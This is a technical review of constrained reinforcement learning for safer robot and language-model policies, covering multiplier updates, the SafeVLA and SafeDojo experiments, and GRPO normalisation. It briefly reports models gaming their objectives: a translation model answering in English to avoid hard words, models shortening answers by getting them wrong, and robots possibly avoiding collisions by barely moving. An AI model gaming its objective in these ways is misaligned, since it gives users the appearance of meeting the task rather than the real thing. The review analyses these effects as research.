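Policies A, B and C from the fixed-penalty example show why a zero gap does not guarantee a good policy. With a budget of 5, L = success − λ(cost − 5). At λ = 1/30, L is 0.733 for both A and C and 0.70 for B. The earlier four-to-five mixture of A and C reaches the same value within the budget, so there is no gap.

But λ = 1/30 does not select that mix, because A, C and every combination of them score equally at that value, including combinations that are over budget. A slightly lower λ selects A and a slightly higher one selects C. Suppose each round of training reaches the best policy for the current λ. A round with A raises λ by 5α because A is over budget by 5, and a round with C lowers it by 4α because C is under budget by 4. These changes balance only if training spends four rounds on A for every five on C. Averaged over training, the robot meets its budget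 and succeeds 73.3% of the time, but the policy saved at the end is either A, with twice the permitted violations, or C, with a success rate of 60%. To get the mix, the developer would have to save both policies and choose between them at random before each attempt.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this problem can arise in very simple tasks. In their example, a robot monitors two rooms joined by a hallway. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the rest as possible in the hallway. When it is in a room, it can stay or return to the hallway, and from the hallway it must enter one of the rooms. The robot can solve the task by flipping a coin at every step to choose between its two options, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

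No fixed set of weights reliably teaches this behaviour. Suppose a step in the hallway earns 1 point and a step in each room earns that room's multiplier. If one room has a higher multiplier, the best policy never visits the other. If the multipliers are equal and above 1, staying in one room forever is optimal. If they are equal and below 1, the robot can go back and forth between the hallway and a single room without losing anything. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the coin flip is no better than any other policy.

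Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the multipliers keep updating and the robot always follows a best policy for their current values, the robot's long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability one. Its reward is below the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. If the updates stop, the guarantee no longer holds, because the policy at any one moment may be far from optimal.

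Their solution is to keep updating λ after training. During training, the policy receives λ as an extra input, set to many different values. In use, λ starts at zero, and the software updates it at regular intervals from the measured results. A household robot that had just knocked over several things would then act more cautiously for a while. To do this, it would have to detect its own violations, because a real kitchen doesn't report them automatically as a simulator does. The guarantee also applies to long-run averages, so it allows damage early on.

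*Saute RL* gives the policy a different extra input, the amount of safety budget left in the current attempt. As *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) explains, the reward is normal while some budget remains and minus infinity once it runs out. The aim is to keep every attempt within budget, not just the average. On the car task, this method had an average cost of 0.22, and at least 99% of attempts had no cost. Its task score was 2.81, slightly below the 2.91 for the multiplier methods.

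### An early-warning signal for the multiplier

A multiplier responds only after collisions have happened. Tetteh and Fleming tested whether an image-recognition model could supply a warning. They used CLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well an image matches a description, and left it unchanged during training. Matches with descriptions of good driving added a bonus to the reward. Matches with descriptions of danger, such as an imminent crash, went into the multiplier update, which replaced the usual excess cost with

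(measured cost − b) + η(v − 0.5).

Here v is the average danger score for the round, between 0 and 1, and η was 0.01 in the main runs. The added term could therefore not exceed 0.005, while the measured cost typically differed from the budget by about 15. Averaging the scores over 20,000 steps also discards their timing, so even a perfect crash detector could not warn of a particular collision.

In the logs of 8,572 rounds from 189 runs, the term never reversed the direction of the update when cost differed from the budget. Tetteh and Fleming then replayed the recorded updates without the term, and λ changed by at most 0.00036. They also trained matching policies without it. Final cost was 40.7 without the term and 40.2 with it, but three runs per version were too few to detect a modest difference. The replay is stronger evidence because it holds the recorded costs fixed, which excludes random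 variation between training runs. It shows that this term was far too small to matter, though a larger or better-timed warning might still work.

Some policies trained with the CLIP signals were still safer. On the hardest of three settings in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the share of attempts that exceeded four times the safety budget fell from 31.6% to 19.4% over ten training runs per method. Since the multiplier term did almost nothing, the main remaining difference was the bonus added to the task reward. A confidence score was meant to reduce this bonus when CLIP's output was uncertain, but in separate checks on the hardest setting it typically left 90–98% of the bonus in place. No experiment on MetaDrive tested the bonus and the confidence score separately.

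Part of the improvement may also come from driving less. On the hardest setting, 28.6% of attempts with the CLIP signals had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without them, although average reward improved. Two sets of runs with the same configuration differed by 11.5 percentage points on the four random seeds they shared, almost as much as the 12.2-point improvement. On the easiest setting, the rate of very high-cost attempts rose from 14.0% to 32.7%, and there was no clear change on the medium setting or in a second simulator.

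## The SafeVLA experiments

SafeVLA, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, applies the adjustable penalty to a household robot that finds and picks up objects in simulated homes. They reported an 83.58% lower cumulative cost of safety violations and a slightly higher success rate than FLaRe, which fine-tunes the same kind of policy for task success alone. They also argue that the policy stays safe when it fails at a task, which would mean that its safe behaviour does not depend on task success.

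### The Safety-CHORES benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built Safety-CHORES in AI2-THOR, a household simulator, using 150,000 computer-generated houses and 800,000 models of objects. Tayal and Nambi, who later reused the benchmark, identify the robot as a Stretch RE1, which has a wheeled base and one arm. One camera faces the direction of travel and another faces the arm. At each step the policy picks one of 20 actions, such as driving 20 cm, turning 6 or 30 degrees, or moving the arm 2 cm.

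The navigation task is to find an object somewhere in the house, and the pick-up task is to grasp an object already in front of the robot. Fetch combines the two. An attempt that exceeds 600 steps counts as a failure.

The benchmark defines five types of hazard, and a short program checks for each:

| Hazard | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides with something in a confined space, where little of the floor around it is reachable |
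| Blind spot | The robot hits an object that it saw earlier but that is now out of view |
| Fragile collection | The robot touches and disturbs an item in a dense cluster of movable objects |
| Critical point | The robot's actions disturb an object that was already unstable, such as a knife on the edge of a table |
| Dangerous equipment | The robot touches and disturbs a listed object, such as a gas canister or a handsaw |

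To find unstable objects, the simulator gives every object a tiny push, records which ones move, and then restores the scene.

A video on the project page by Zhang and colleagues shows how several hazards can occur in one successful attempt to find and hold a bowl. A policy without safety training pushes a cooler across the floor, catches on a bathtub and scatters a set of billiard balls, then repeatedly hits a drawer with its arm before picking up the bowl.

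The training code adds the five costs together, so SafeVLA has one budget and one multiplier, although the CMDP allows a separate budget for each hazard. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues used only robot cost and object cost, and a step that moved two or more objects had a cost of 2. The total costs in the main results are identical in both versions despite the different definitions, so the five hazards may be a later classification of the same recorded violations.

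### The starting model and the training run

SafeVLA starts from SPOC, a policy trained on millions of frames of shortest-path demonstrations, which probably contain few careful detours. SPOC is also small for a VLA. Its visual encoder and action decoder each use a three-layer transformer, whereas OpenVLA-7B has about 7 billion parameters. Results from SPOC may not carry over to models of that size, or to policies that output continuous movements.

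The 20% budgets that Zhang and colleagues set allow about 2.5 violations per attempt on navigation, 1.4 on pick-up and 8.7 on fetch, judging by FLaRe's test results. They chose a relative budget to avoid an arbitrary absolute number. But this makes the budget looser when the baseline commits more violations, so the fetch robot is allowed six times as many as the pick-up robot.

The multiplier λ starts at 0.001, so the first updates train almost entirely for task success. On navigation, the starting model averages 13.5 violations, 11 over budget. With a step size of 0.035 and the update rule in the appendix, λ would rise by about 0.39 per round and pass 1, where safety and the task have equal weight, in the third round. If the software rescaled each change to λ, as Tetteh and Fleming's driving code did, this would take about 30 rounds. Either would be early in training. The training code collects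 128 steps from each of 32 simulated environments per round, so the 15 million steps used for navigation and pick-up take about 3,700 rounds, and the 25 million used for fetch take about 6,100.

On navigation, cost usually fell below the budget within the first million steps and stayed there. Success rose fastest during the same period, so the two objectives do not seem to have conflicted much early on. The multiplier climbed quickly at first and took longer than cost to settle.

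### Success and cost against FLaRe

The table gives success rate followed by average cumulative cost.

| Policy | Navigation | Pick-up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC-DINOv2 (starting model) | 0.430 / 13.504 | 0.860 / 10.288 | 0.140 / 13.970 |
| FLaRe (reward only) | 0.822 / 12.356 | 0.912 / 7.076 | 0.605 / 43.364 |
| SafeVLA | 0.865 / 1.854 | 0.928 / 0.372 | 0.637 / 8.084 |

Compared with FLaRe, SafeVLA reduced safety cost by 85% on navigation, 95% on pick-up and 81% on fetch. The headline reduction of 83.58% matches the fall in the three costs added together. Fetch influences that figure most because it accounts for 69% of FLaRe's total cost. A simple average of the three reductions would give SafeVLA a more favourable figure of 87%.

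The gains in success, which range from 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points, are much less certain. With 171 to 200 attempts per task, chance could easily produce differences of that size. The table also gives only one result for each method, with no spread over repeated training runs. The results show no sign that the safety constraint reduced success, but they are weak evidence that the constraint increased it.

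FLaRe, which trained the same starting model on reward alone, raised success on every task but had mixed effects on safety. Its safety cost was slightly lower than the starting model's on navigation, about 30% lower on pick-up and three times as high on fetch. This is a closer comparison than Fan and colleagues could make between separately released models, and it suggests that training for success alone can make a policy considerably more destructive on some tasks.

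Making the target easier to recognise did not make the robot safer on navigation. Zhang and colleagues tested a larger version of SPOC with and without boxes marking the target object in the camera image. The boxes raised navigation success from 0.38 to 0.849, but average cost hardly changed, from 17.6 to 17.5.

SafeVLA's fetch cost is 8.084 in the main results and 8.984 in the table of visual tests. The budget was about 8.7, so the policy met it by the first figure and slightly exceeded it by the second. The cost breakdown in the paper's first version shows that the discrepancy comes from object cost, which is 0.154 in one table and 1.054 in the other. The higher number looks more plausible, because object cost on fetch was between 0.837 and 1.167 in all four visual tests. Using it would reduce the headline improvement only to 82.1%.

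Even the lower figure means eight violations per fetch attempt. *VLSA* (2025), which proposes adding a safety layer to an existing policy without retraining it, criticises SafeVLA for treating safety as a soft objective and for the amount of computation retraining requires. The first criticism applies to any budget above zero, although a budget is still stricter than an ordinary reward penalty.

Zhang and colleagues also break cost down by hazard. The totals are close to those for navigation:

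| Hazard | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collection | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 |

The SafeVLA paper describes the improvement as consistent across all five hazards. That is true relative to SPOC, but SafeVLA had more violations involving dangerous equipment than FLaRe. Over 200 attempts, SafeVLA would have 13 of these violations and FLaRe 4, a difference that one attempt with prolonged contact could explain. Still, corners and blind spots make up 96% of FLaRe's cost, and a single limit on total cost gives a scrape against a wall the same weight as contact with a gas canister. Training can meet such a limit without reducing violations involving the rarer and more serious hazards.

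### Changing the penalty, the budget and the scenes

To test the adjustable multiplier, Zhang and colleagues trained versions of SafeVLA with constant penalty weights. The adjustable version had a higher success rate than any constant-weight version that met the same cost limit. This is a fairer comparison than the one with FLaRe-RS, whose single weight may not have been tuned. But in theory, a constant weight equal to the multiplier's final value has the same best policy, so the advantage must come from how the weight changed during training or from gaps between the constant weights they tried. *SafeDojo*'s comparison on its bowl task found almost no difference in safe success.

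SafeVLA also tested two other ways of adjusting the multiplier. PID control gave similar results on navigation and fetch, but on pick-up it lowered success from 0.928 to 0.862 and raised cost from 0.372 to 2.27. An augmented Lagrangian reached the highest fetch success, 0.673, at a cost of 7.99, but its navigation cost of 3.33 exceeded the budget. Both methods also exceeded the approximate pick-up budget of 1.4. As in Tetteh and Fleming's driving runs, the more elaborate methods were not reliably better.

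Zhang and colleagues varied the budget on navigation:

| Budget, as a share of FLaRe's cost | Total cost | Object cost | Robot cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.909 | 0.409 | 5.500 | 0.868 |
| 20% | 1.854 | 0.156 | 1.698 | 0.865 |
| 10% | 1.162 | 0.198 | 0.964 | 0.822 |

Tightening the budget from 50% to 20% removed more than two-thirds of the cost and left success almost unchanged. Tightening it again to 10% lowered total cost further, entirely through robot cost, while object cost rose slightly. Success was 4.3 points lower than at 20%, which could be chance, and the policy still matched FLaRe's success rate of 0.822 with less than a tenth of its cost. On this task, a fairly strict budget seems to reduce success only slightly. The experiment did not test budgets below 10%, so it does not show how strict a budget must be before the robot stops attempting the task.

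The training scenes mattered at least as much as the penalty. Zhang and colleagues trained one policy with the full SafeVLA method but in simplified one-room scenes without the five hazards. Its cost was 5.01, nearly three times SafeVLA's 1.854, and its success rate was 0.645 instead of 0.865. This policy also did worse than FLaRe-RS on both measures, so the multiplier alone does not explain SafeVLA's results. One likely reason is that a robot with little to hit easily stays within its budget, so the multiplier falls towards zero and the robot trains almost as if for reward alone.

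This experiment removed the hazards and also reduced the scenes to one room, so it does not isolate the effect of the hazards. A policy trained in a single room gets no practice at going through doorways or searching a house, which could account for much of the drop in task success. Training in multi-room houses without the hazards would separate the two effects.

The training method also reduced safety violations in four other starting models, built on the EmbCLIP and Embodied-Codebook designs. The average number of violations per attempt fell by 24 to 36, and success rates changed by between −3.8 and +6.7 percentage points.

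### Whether safety depends on success

Zhang and colleagues conclude that SafeVLA's learned safety is "largely decoupled from task success". Their first piece of evidence is the correlation between an attempt's cumulative cost and its success, which was −0.3946 for FLaRe and −0.1793 for SafeVLA. For both policies, attempts with a higher cumulative cost were more likely to fail.

For SafeVLA, the p-value for the correlation between cost and success was 0.01357. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would appear in about 1.4% of samples. Zhang and colleagues used a 1% significance level and treated the result as showing no correlation. At the more common 5% level, it would count as evidence of a correlation.

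A correlation that misses a significance threshold may still not be zero. SafeVLA's coefficient and p-value imply about 189 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.31 to −0.04, so the link could be anywhere from negligible to moderate. If the two policies' attempts are treated as independent samples, the difference between their correlations has a p-value of about 0.02, so SafeVLA's correlation is not significantly weaker than FLaRe's at the 1% level.

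A correlation coefficient also depends on how much cost varies. The highest cost of any attempt in this test was 10 for SafeVLA and 358 for FLaRe. Even if each extra violation lowered the chance of success equally for both policies, SafeVLA's correlation would be weaker because its costs vary less.

The average difference in cost between failed and successful attempts is easier to interpret:

difference = |r| · σ / √(p(1 − p)),

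where r is the correlation, σ the standard deviation of cost and p the success rate. Zhang and colleagues do not report σ, but their other figures limit it. The 189 attempts probably come from navigation, since the other two test sets are smaller than that. SafeVLA's costs averaged 1.854 and never exceeded 10, so σ can be at most 3.9 and the difference at most about 2 violations. FLaRe had one success with a cost of 326 and one failure with a cost of 358, so its σ is at least 32 and the difference at least about 33.

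SafeVLA's failed attempts therefore do little more damage than its successful ones in absolute terms. But a difference of up to 2 is large relative to its average cost of 1.854, and failures could still have twice the cost of successes. By the same figures, FLaRe's two worst attempts would account for more than a quarter of all its violations on navigation, so a few attempts strongly affect its average.

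Tests that make the task harder or impossible give better evidence, because they change success directly. When Zhang and colleagues garbled the instructions, SafeVLA's success fell from 0.865 to 0.296, but its cost rose only from 1.854 to 2.547. Reordering the instructions lowered SafeVLA's success to 0.195 and its cost to 1.285. With synonyms in the instructions, FLaRe's success fell from 0.822 to 0.570 and its cost more than tripled, from 12.356 to 41.475, while SafeVLA's cost was 2.51.

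The researchers also built a set of scenes with unfamiliar goals and instructions, in which almost every attempt failed. The average cost was 2.20 for SafeVLA, 14.63 for SPOC and 71.68 for FLaRe. SafeVLA typically explored cautiously for a while and then often moved very little, while the other policies kept colliding with things. FLaRe's reward-only training seems to have taught it to keep trying regardless of damage.

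By this comparison, SPOC's safety hardly depends on success either. It is about equally unsafe when the task is impossible, with a cost of 14.63 compared with its usual 13.5 on navigation and 14.0 on fetch.

Some of SafeVLA's advantage may come from moving less. When a task is impossible, stopping is the right response and better for a household than dozens of collisions, but it doesn't show that the robot can avoid obstacles while moving. Reporting violations per metre travelled alongside the totals would distinguish careful movement from inactivity.

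### New surroundings and new rules

Zhang and colleagues tested SafeVLA in scenes with altered wall and floor colours, lighting, or object materials. The table again gives success and cost.

| Task | No change | Colour | Lighting | Material | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.865 / 1.854 | 0.804 / 3.095 | 0.833 / 2.490 | 0.839 / 2.983 | 0.817 / 3.212 |
| Pick-up | 0.928 / 0.372 | 0.902 / 1.816 | 0.928 / 0.687 | 0.916 / 0.638 | 0.903 / 0.406 |
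| Fetch | 0.637 / 8.984 | 0.602 / 15.337 | 0.605 / 8.516 | 0.653 / 8.244 | 0.589 / 12.496 |

The project page describes the effect of these changes as minimal. That is fair for the success rate, which fell by about 4 points on average on navigation and less on the other tasks. Cost varied more, rising by an average of 59% on navigation and, with altered colours, exceeding the approximate training budget on all three tasks. SafeVLA still had far lower costs in the altered scenes than FLaRe had in normal ones. On pick-up and fetch, combining all three changes produced lower costs than changing colour alone, so some of the variation is probably random.

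Results were steadier on DivScene, a dataset with 81 scene types, including shops and hospitals. SafeVLA averaged a success rate of 0.39 and a safety cost of 1.0, while FLaRe averaged 0.37 and 10.5.

Read literally, the five hazard rules also don't penalise a robot that drives into a sofa in plain view in the middle of a large room. To look for missing rules, Zhang and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to review unsafe behaviour, and selected five more rules from its suggestions. These covered walls, doors, fallen objects, electrical appliances and pointless movement such as spinning on the spot. The costs under these five rules add up to 0.53 per attempt for SafeVLA and 8.15 for FLaRe, although the paper gives FLaRe's total as 11.14.

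The SafeVLA paper presents this result as evidence that the model learned a general form of safety and not just the original rules. But the original rules already caught between 95% and 100% of the violations that each new rule flagged, so SafeVLA had been trained to avoid nearly all of this behaviour. The overlap suggests that the original rules miss little of what GPT-4 found, but it also makes the experiment a weak test of how SafeVLA handles unfamiliar hazards.

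### The real-robot demonstration

Zhang and colleagues also ran a pick-up task on a physical robot with two arms and robotic hands. They report that the robot avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, and they provide videos but no success rate or count of violations. The demonstration shows that a policy trained this way can run on real hardware, but not how much of the improvement in safety carries over from simulation.

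The physical setup also differed from the main experiments. A separate vision model converted camera images into the positions and orientations of objects, whereas the simulated policy worked from the images directly. The team also tuned the simulator's physics to match the real robot's movements. The demonstration covered only pick-up, the task with the lowest safety cost in simulation. It did not include driving through a house, where SafeVLA's remaining violations came mostly from corners and blind spots.

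## Normalising task and safety signals separately

SafeVLA needs one critic for reward and another for cost. A critic for a large VLA can be about as big as the policy itself, so some newer methods use GRPO, which has no critic. GRPO includes a normalisation step, which divides by the group's standard deviation. With a multiplier added to GRPO, training can either combine reward and cost and then normalise the result, or normalise each signal before combining them.

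### Two orders, two sets of weights

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compare the two orders in a method that adds multipliers and cost budgets to GRPO. For attempt i with reward r_i and cost c_i, combining first gives

S_i = λ_R r_i − λ c_i and A_i = (S_i − S̄) / σ_S,

while normalising first gives

A_i = λ_R (r_i − r̄)/σ_r − λ (c_i − c̄)/σ_c.

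A bar marks the group average, σ is the group standard deviation, and λ_R is the weight on reward. Each further constraint adds a cost term with its own multiplier.

Suppose a robot makes four attempts to fetch the cup, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and costs of 0, 4, 0 and 4. Setting λ_R to 1 gives these advantages:

| Attempt | Combine first, λ = 0.25 | Combine first, λ = 1 | Normalise first, λ = 0.25 | Normalise first, λ = 1 |
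|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup delivered, no collisions | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Cup delivered, four collisions | 0 | −0.73 | 0.75 | 0 |
| No cup, no collisions | 0 | 0.73 | −0.75 | 0 |
| No cup, four collisions | −1.41 | −1.21 | −1.25 | −2 |

If training combines the reward and cost before normalising, the normalised reward has an effective weight of λ_R σ_r/σ_S and the normalised cost has an effective weight of λσ_c/σ_S. With σ_r = 0.5 and σ_c = 2, raising λ from 0.25 to 1 increases σ_S from 0.71 to 2.06. The reward's effective weight then falls from 0.71 to 0.24, while the cost's rises only from 0.71 to 0.97. Quadrupling λ therefore strengthens the safety signal by about a third and cuts the task signal by two-thirds. If training normalises each signal first, the reward's weight stays at 1 and the cost's weight equals λ, rising from 0.25 to 1.

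Theorem 4.1 in the paper by Girgis and colleagues describes how one group's update responds to a small change in one multiplier. The multipliers and the reward weight always add up to 1, so raising one multiplier lowers the other weights whether combining or normalising comes first. When combining comes first, the change also alters σ_S, by an amount that depends on the covariance between the combined score and that multiplier's cost. Since σ_S divides every term, this also changes the influence of the reward and all the other constraints. Normalising first removes this additional effect.

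When the reward and constraints are combined before normalising, the shared denominator scales every term in a group by the same factor. This changes the length of the group's update but not its direction, so before clipping, the update points in the same direction as the original Lagrangian's, whether there is one constraint or several. Girgis and colleagues describe the denominator as changing the relative weights of the reward and the other constraints, which overstates the problem within a single group.

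The distortion appears when training adds up the updates from many groups. Suppose all four attempts deliver the cup and two of them have four collisions each. With λ = 0.01, the combined scores are 1, 0.96, 1 and 0.96, which normalise to advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Any positive λ gives the same advantages. Likewise, when all four attempts have the same cost, the reward has its full influence even if λ_R is close to zero. So when only one signal varies within a group, combining the signals before normalising cancels that signal's weight. Normalising each signal first applies the weight after the division, so a small λ still produces a small update.

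### What separate normalisation changes

Normalising first has its own drawback, because it changes the training objective. Girgis and colleagues concede that it does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective, and claim only that it gives a more stable learning signal.

With λ_R = 1, the original Lagrangian subtracts λ reward points for each violation in every scene. After separate normalisation, the penalty per violation is λσ_r/σ_c, which depends on the other attempts in the group. In the cup example at λ = 1, the penalty is 0.25 points. If the two unsafe attempts had 40 collisions each instead of four, the penalty would be 0.025 points and all four advantages would stay the same. Training therefore penalises each collision least in the scenes where the number of collisions varies most between attempts.

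*BalCapRL* (2026), a method for training image-captioning models, proves that outputs with equal weighted sums of rewards can get different advantages when each reward is normalised separately. In the cup example at λ = 0.25, the second and third attempts have the same combined score, yet normalising first gives them advantages of 0.75 and −0.75. *BalCapRL* presents this as a benefit, since the update keeps more information about each reward. However, a developer who chose a cost budget to solve a particular constrained problem is no longer solving exactly that problem. The multiplier update still uses the measured cost, so training can bring average cost down to the budget. But the resulting policy may not be the best one within the budget, and the zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues no longer applies directly.

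Separate normalisation also magnifies trivial differences. If four attempts have costs of 0, 0, 0 and 0.01, the last one gets a standardised cost of 1.73, the same as if its cost were 40. When every attempt in a group is practically safe, noise in the cost signal can therefore change the policy as much as a serious accident would.

One possible fix is to set a minimum for the standard deviation. Rownak and colleagues do this in their hybrid-vehicle controller, where the minimum is a small constant plus a multiple of the average size of the returns. This works well for returns that are large and nearly identical. For costs close to zero, the multiple is also close to zero, so the minimum is roughly the constant alone. A constant of 0.1 would reduce the standardised cost in the example from 1.73 to 0.075 or less. But the developer would have to choose the constant in the units of the cost,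 which brings back some of the dependence on units that normalisation was meant to remove.

Magnification can also help because it strengthens the signal against each violation as violations become rarer, which is when a fixed penalty has little effect. If the cost is 1 for an attempt with a violation and 0 otherwise, a single violation in a group of 16 attempts gets a standardised cost of 3.87. When half the attempts have violations, each violation gets a standardised cost of 1.

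### Tests in a grid world, driving and arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders in a small simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal. One-fifth of the tiles are lava, and the agent must keep its battery above 10% charge. Each kind of violation had a limit of 1%. Over five training runs, combining first drove both violation rates almost to zero early on and kept them there, even though the multipliers were small, but learning varied more between runs. In two further versions, one with no battery limit and one with a looser limit of 10%, combining first also produced a final policy that was worse at the task. Normalising first let violations rise towards the limit, which allowed the agent to reach the goal more often.

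They also tried constant weights. When they combined the signals before normalising, a lava weight of 0.01 was enough to cut visits to lava nearly to the minimum. When they normalised each signal first, visits fell gradually as the weight increased. The difference may arise because, with combining first, any positive weight on lava has its full effect once all the attempts in a group reach the goal.

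The driving test is closer to robotics. Girgis and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan four seconds of driving on the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark. The reward covered progress, comfort and similar aims. Three constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The table gives results for real scenes, followed by synthetic scenes in which the car starts slightly out of position.

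| Training | No at-fault collision | Within drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine, then normalise | 0.955 / 0.810 | 0.887 / 0.784 | 0.868 / 0.939 | 0.743 / 0.436 |
| Normalise, then combine | 0.957 / 0.853 | 0.928 / 0.830 | 0.796 / 0.863 | 0.774 / 0.516 |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.986 / 0.895 | 0.891 / 0.812 | 0.721 / 0.767 | 0.737 / 0.536 |

Normalising the signals before combining them improved safety in both kinds of scene but lowered progress by 7 to 8 points. Before reinforcement learning, the model had overall scores of 0.651 and 0.444, so combining the signals first left it slightly worse on the synthetic scenes. On real scenes, PPO's at-fault collision rate was about a third of the better GRPO version's (1.4% against 4.3%), but PPO made less progress. No method reached 99% for staying within the drivable area. The table has only one result per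 method, so it does not show how much the scores would vary if training were repeated.

When the signals were combined before being normalised, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the reward weight fell almost to zero, yet progress kept increasing and the car kept leaving the drivable area too often. The effect was even clearer with constant weights. Girgis and colleagues gave the drivable area 80% of the total weight, and compliance still fell from 0.789 to 0.643. The formula predicts this for groups in which all the plans stay on the road or all leave it. The constraint doesn't vary within such a group, so only the reward affects the update, and it does so at full strength despite its low weight. When they normalised first, the drivable-area score improved within about 1,000 steps and progress fell, in line with the multipliers.

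They also tested a reward equal to the overall score, which drops to zero after any serious violation. The model trained with it scored 0.612 and 0.381, both below the starting model's scores. Making the task reward conditional on safety gives unsafe successes no reward, but a plan with one violation then gets the same reward as a plan with several.

In the third test, language models solved school arithmetic problems. The reward favoured short answers, with constraints on correctness and format. Correctness stands in for safety here because a model can shorten its answers by getting them wrong.

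| Model size (parameters) | Required correctness | Combine first | Normalise first | PPO with multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

Normalising the signals before combining them gave more correct answers at every model size, although PPO matched it on the largest model. According to the appendix, the models met all the thresholds on the training problems and performed slightly worse in testing. But the gap was 22 points for the largest model when the signals were combined first, so a policy that meets its limits in training can miss them by a wide margin on new problems.

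Girgis and colleagues warn that adding a constraint the policy can never satisfy can stall progress on the others. The weights in their method add up to 1, so the impossible constraint keeps gaining weight until little is left for the task or the other safety rules.

### Unequal variation and unequal difficulty

Two related methods normalise several rewards separately but use constant weights, with no budget or multiplier. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary GRPO gives the most influence to whichever reward varies most. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is σ_i/σ, its standard deviation divided by that of the total. After separate normalisation, this correlation is 1/√K for each of K rewards. Multiplying a reward by a constant no longer changes the ranking of attempts, so doubling the number of steps at which a robot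 records the same contact would not double the penalty.

Their translation experiment gives an extreme example of one objective dominating the other. They trained a model to translate English into Japanese accurately and readably. With ordinary GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and the model sometimes avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. Separate normalisation raised readability slightly, to 0.69, and accuracy to 0.66.

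*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that normalises the combined advantages over the whole training batch. As an alternative, the team also tested GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. On a task where a small language model had to call software tools in a set format, this version averaged 29.3% accuracy over five runs, and the model never learned the format. Ordinary GRPO reached 30.2% accuracy and used the correct format in 76.3% of answers, while GDPO reached 32.8% and 80.7%.

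Scaling two objectives equally does not stop the easier one from dominating. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for correct and short answers to mathematics problems, it learned to be brief within about 100 training steps, and correctness dropped. In a larger model, reducing the weight on brevity to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran too long. A robot may have the same problem, because standing still is an easier way to avoid collisions than learning to move carefully.

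Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct raised accuracy on a hard competition set from 53.1% to 57.7%. Copying this rule for safety would be risky. If a robot got credit for avoiding damage only when it delivered the cup, a harmless failure would earn no more credit than one that broke the vase.

### SafeDojo's imagined attempts

*SafeDojo* applies separate normalisation to a VLA that controls a robot arm. The policy is a version of OpenVLA-OFT with 7 billion parameters. One round of training inside the video model works as follows:

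1. The policy proposes 16 attempts from the same starting image and instruction. It chooses eight movements at a time, and the video model predicts the eight frames that would follow.
2. A success predictor examines each imagined frame and estimates whether the task is complete. The average over all steps is the reward.
3. A separate contact predictor takes the video model's internal representation of the scene and the eight proposed movements, and estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The average of the 16 highest probabilities is the cost.
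4. Training normalises reward and cost separately over the 16 attempts and subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage.
5. The multiplier changes by 0.05 times the difference between the group's average cost and a budget of 0.2.

Using only the 16 highest probabilities keeps short collisions from being diluted in a long attempt. If the robot pressed against an obstacle for 16 of 240 steps and the predictions were perfect, averaging over all steps would give a cost of 0.07, while *SafeDojo* would give 1.

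The method needs examples of collisions but collects them before policy training. For each suite of four tasks, the developers used 1,500 simulated attempts, half of them with collisions, to train the video model and the contact predictor. By comparison, their rerun of SafeVLA had 4,282 unsafe attempts while training on one suite. This difference matters little in a simulator but would matter a great deal on a real robot.

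### Results on SafeLIBERO

SafeLIBERO adds obstacles to LIBERO's tabletop tasks. Level I places them near the target object, and Level II places them further away along the robot's path. All the methods started from the same model, which had learned from collision-free demonstrations, and were then trained on Level I only. The last row shows *SafeDojo*'s full method. The collision-free columns average the published results for the 16 tasks at each level, and all figures are percentages.

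| Training | Level I success | Level I safe success | Level I collision-free | Level II success | Level II safe success | Level II collision-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 52.12 | 39.00 | 63.88 | 52.12 | 43.38 | 70.62 |
| Reward only (PPO) | 54.12 | 39.88 | 61.38 | 52.12 | 43.25 | 70.38 |
| Reward only, imagined video (WMPO) | 60.62 | 44.88 | 64.38 | 55.75 | 46.12 | 68.25 |
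| Reward and cost (SafeVLA) | 54.25 | 45.00 | 71.25 | 56.50 | 49.50 | 75.88 |
| Reward and cost, imagined video | 64.50 | 53.25 | 72.75 | 57.00 | 49.62 | 73.75 |

On Level I, *SafeDojo* beat SafeVLA by 8.25 points on safe success, almost entirely because it completed more tasks. Both policies had a collision in about 17% of their successful attempts, compared with 26% for PPO, and their overall collision-free rates differed by only 1.5 points. Training with a cost signal seems to have made both policies safer, while training in imagined video mainly improved task performance. WMPO, which uses imagined video without a cost signal, also completed more tasks than PPO but was hardly any safer.

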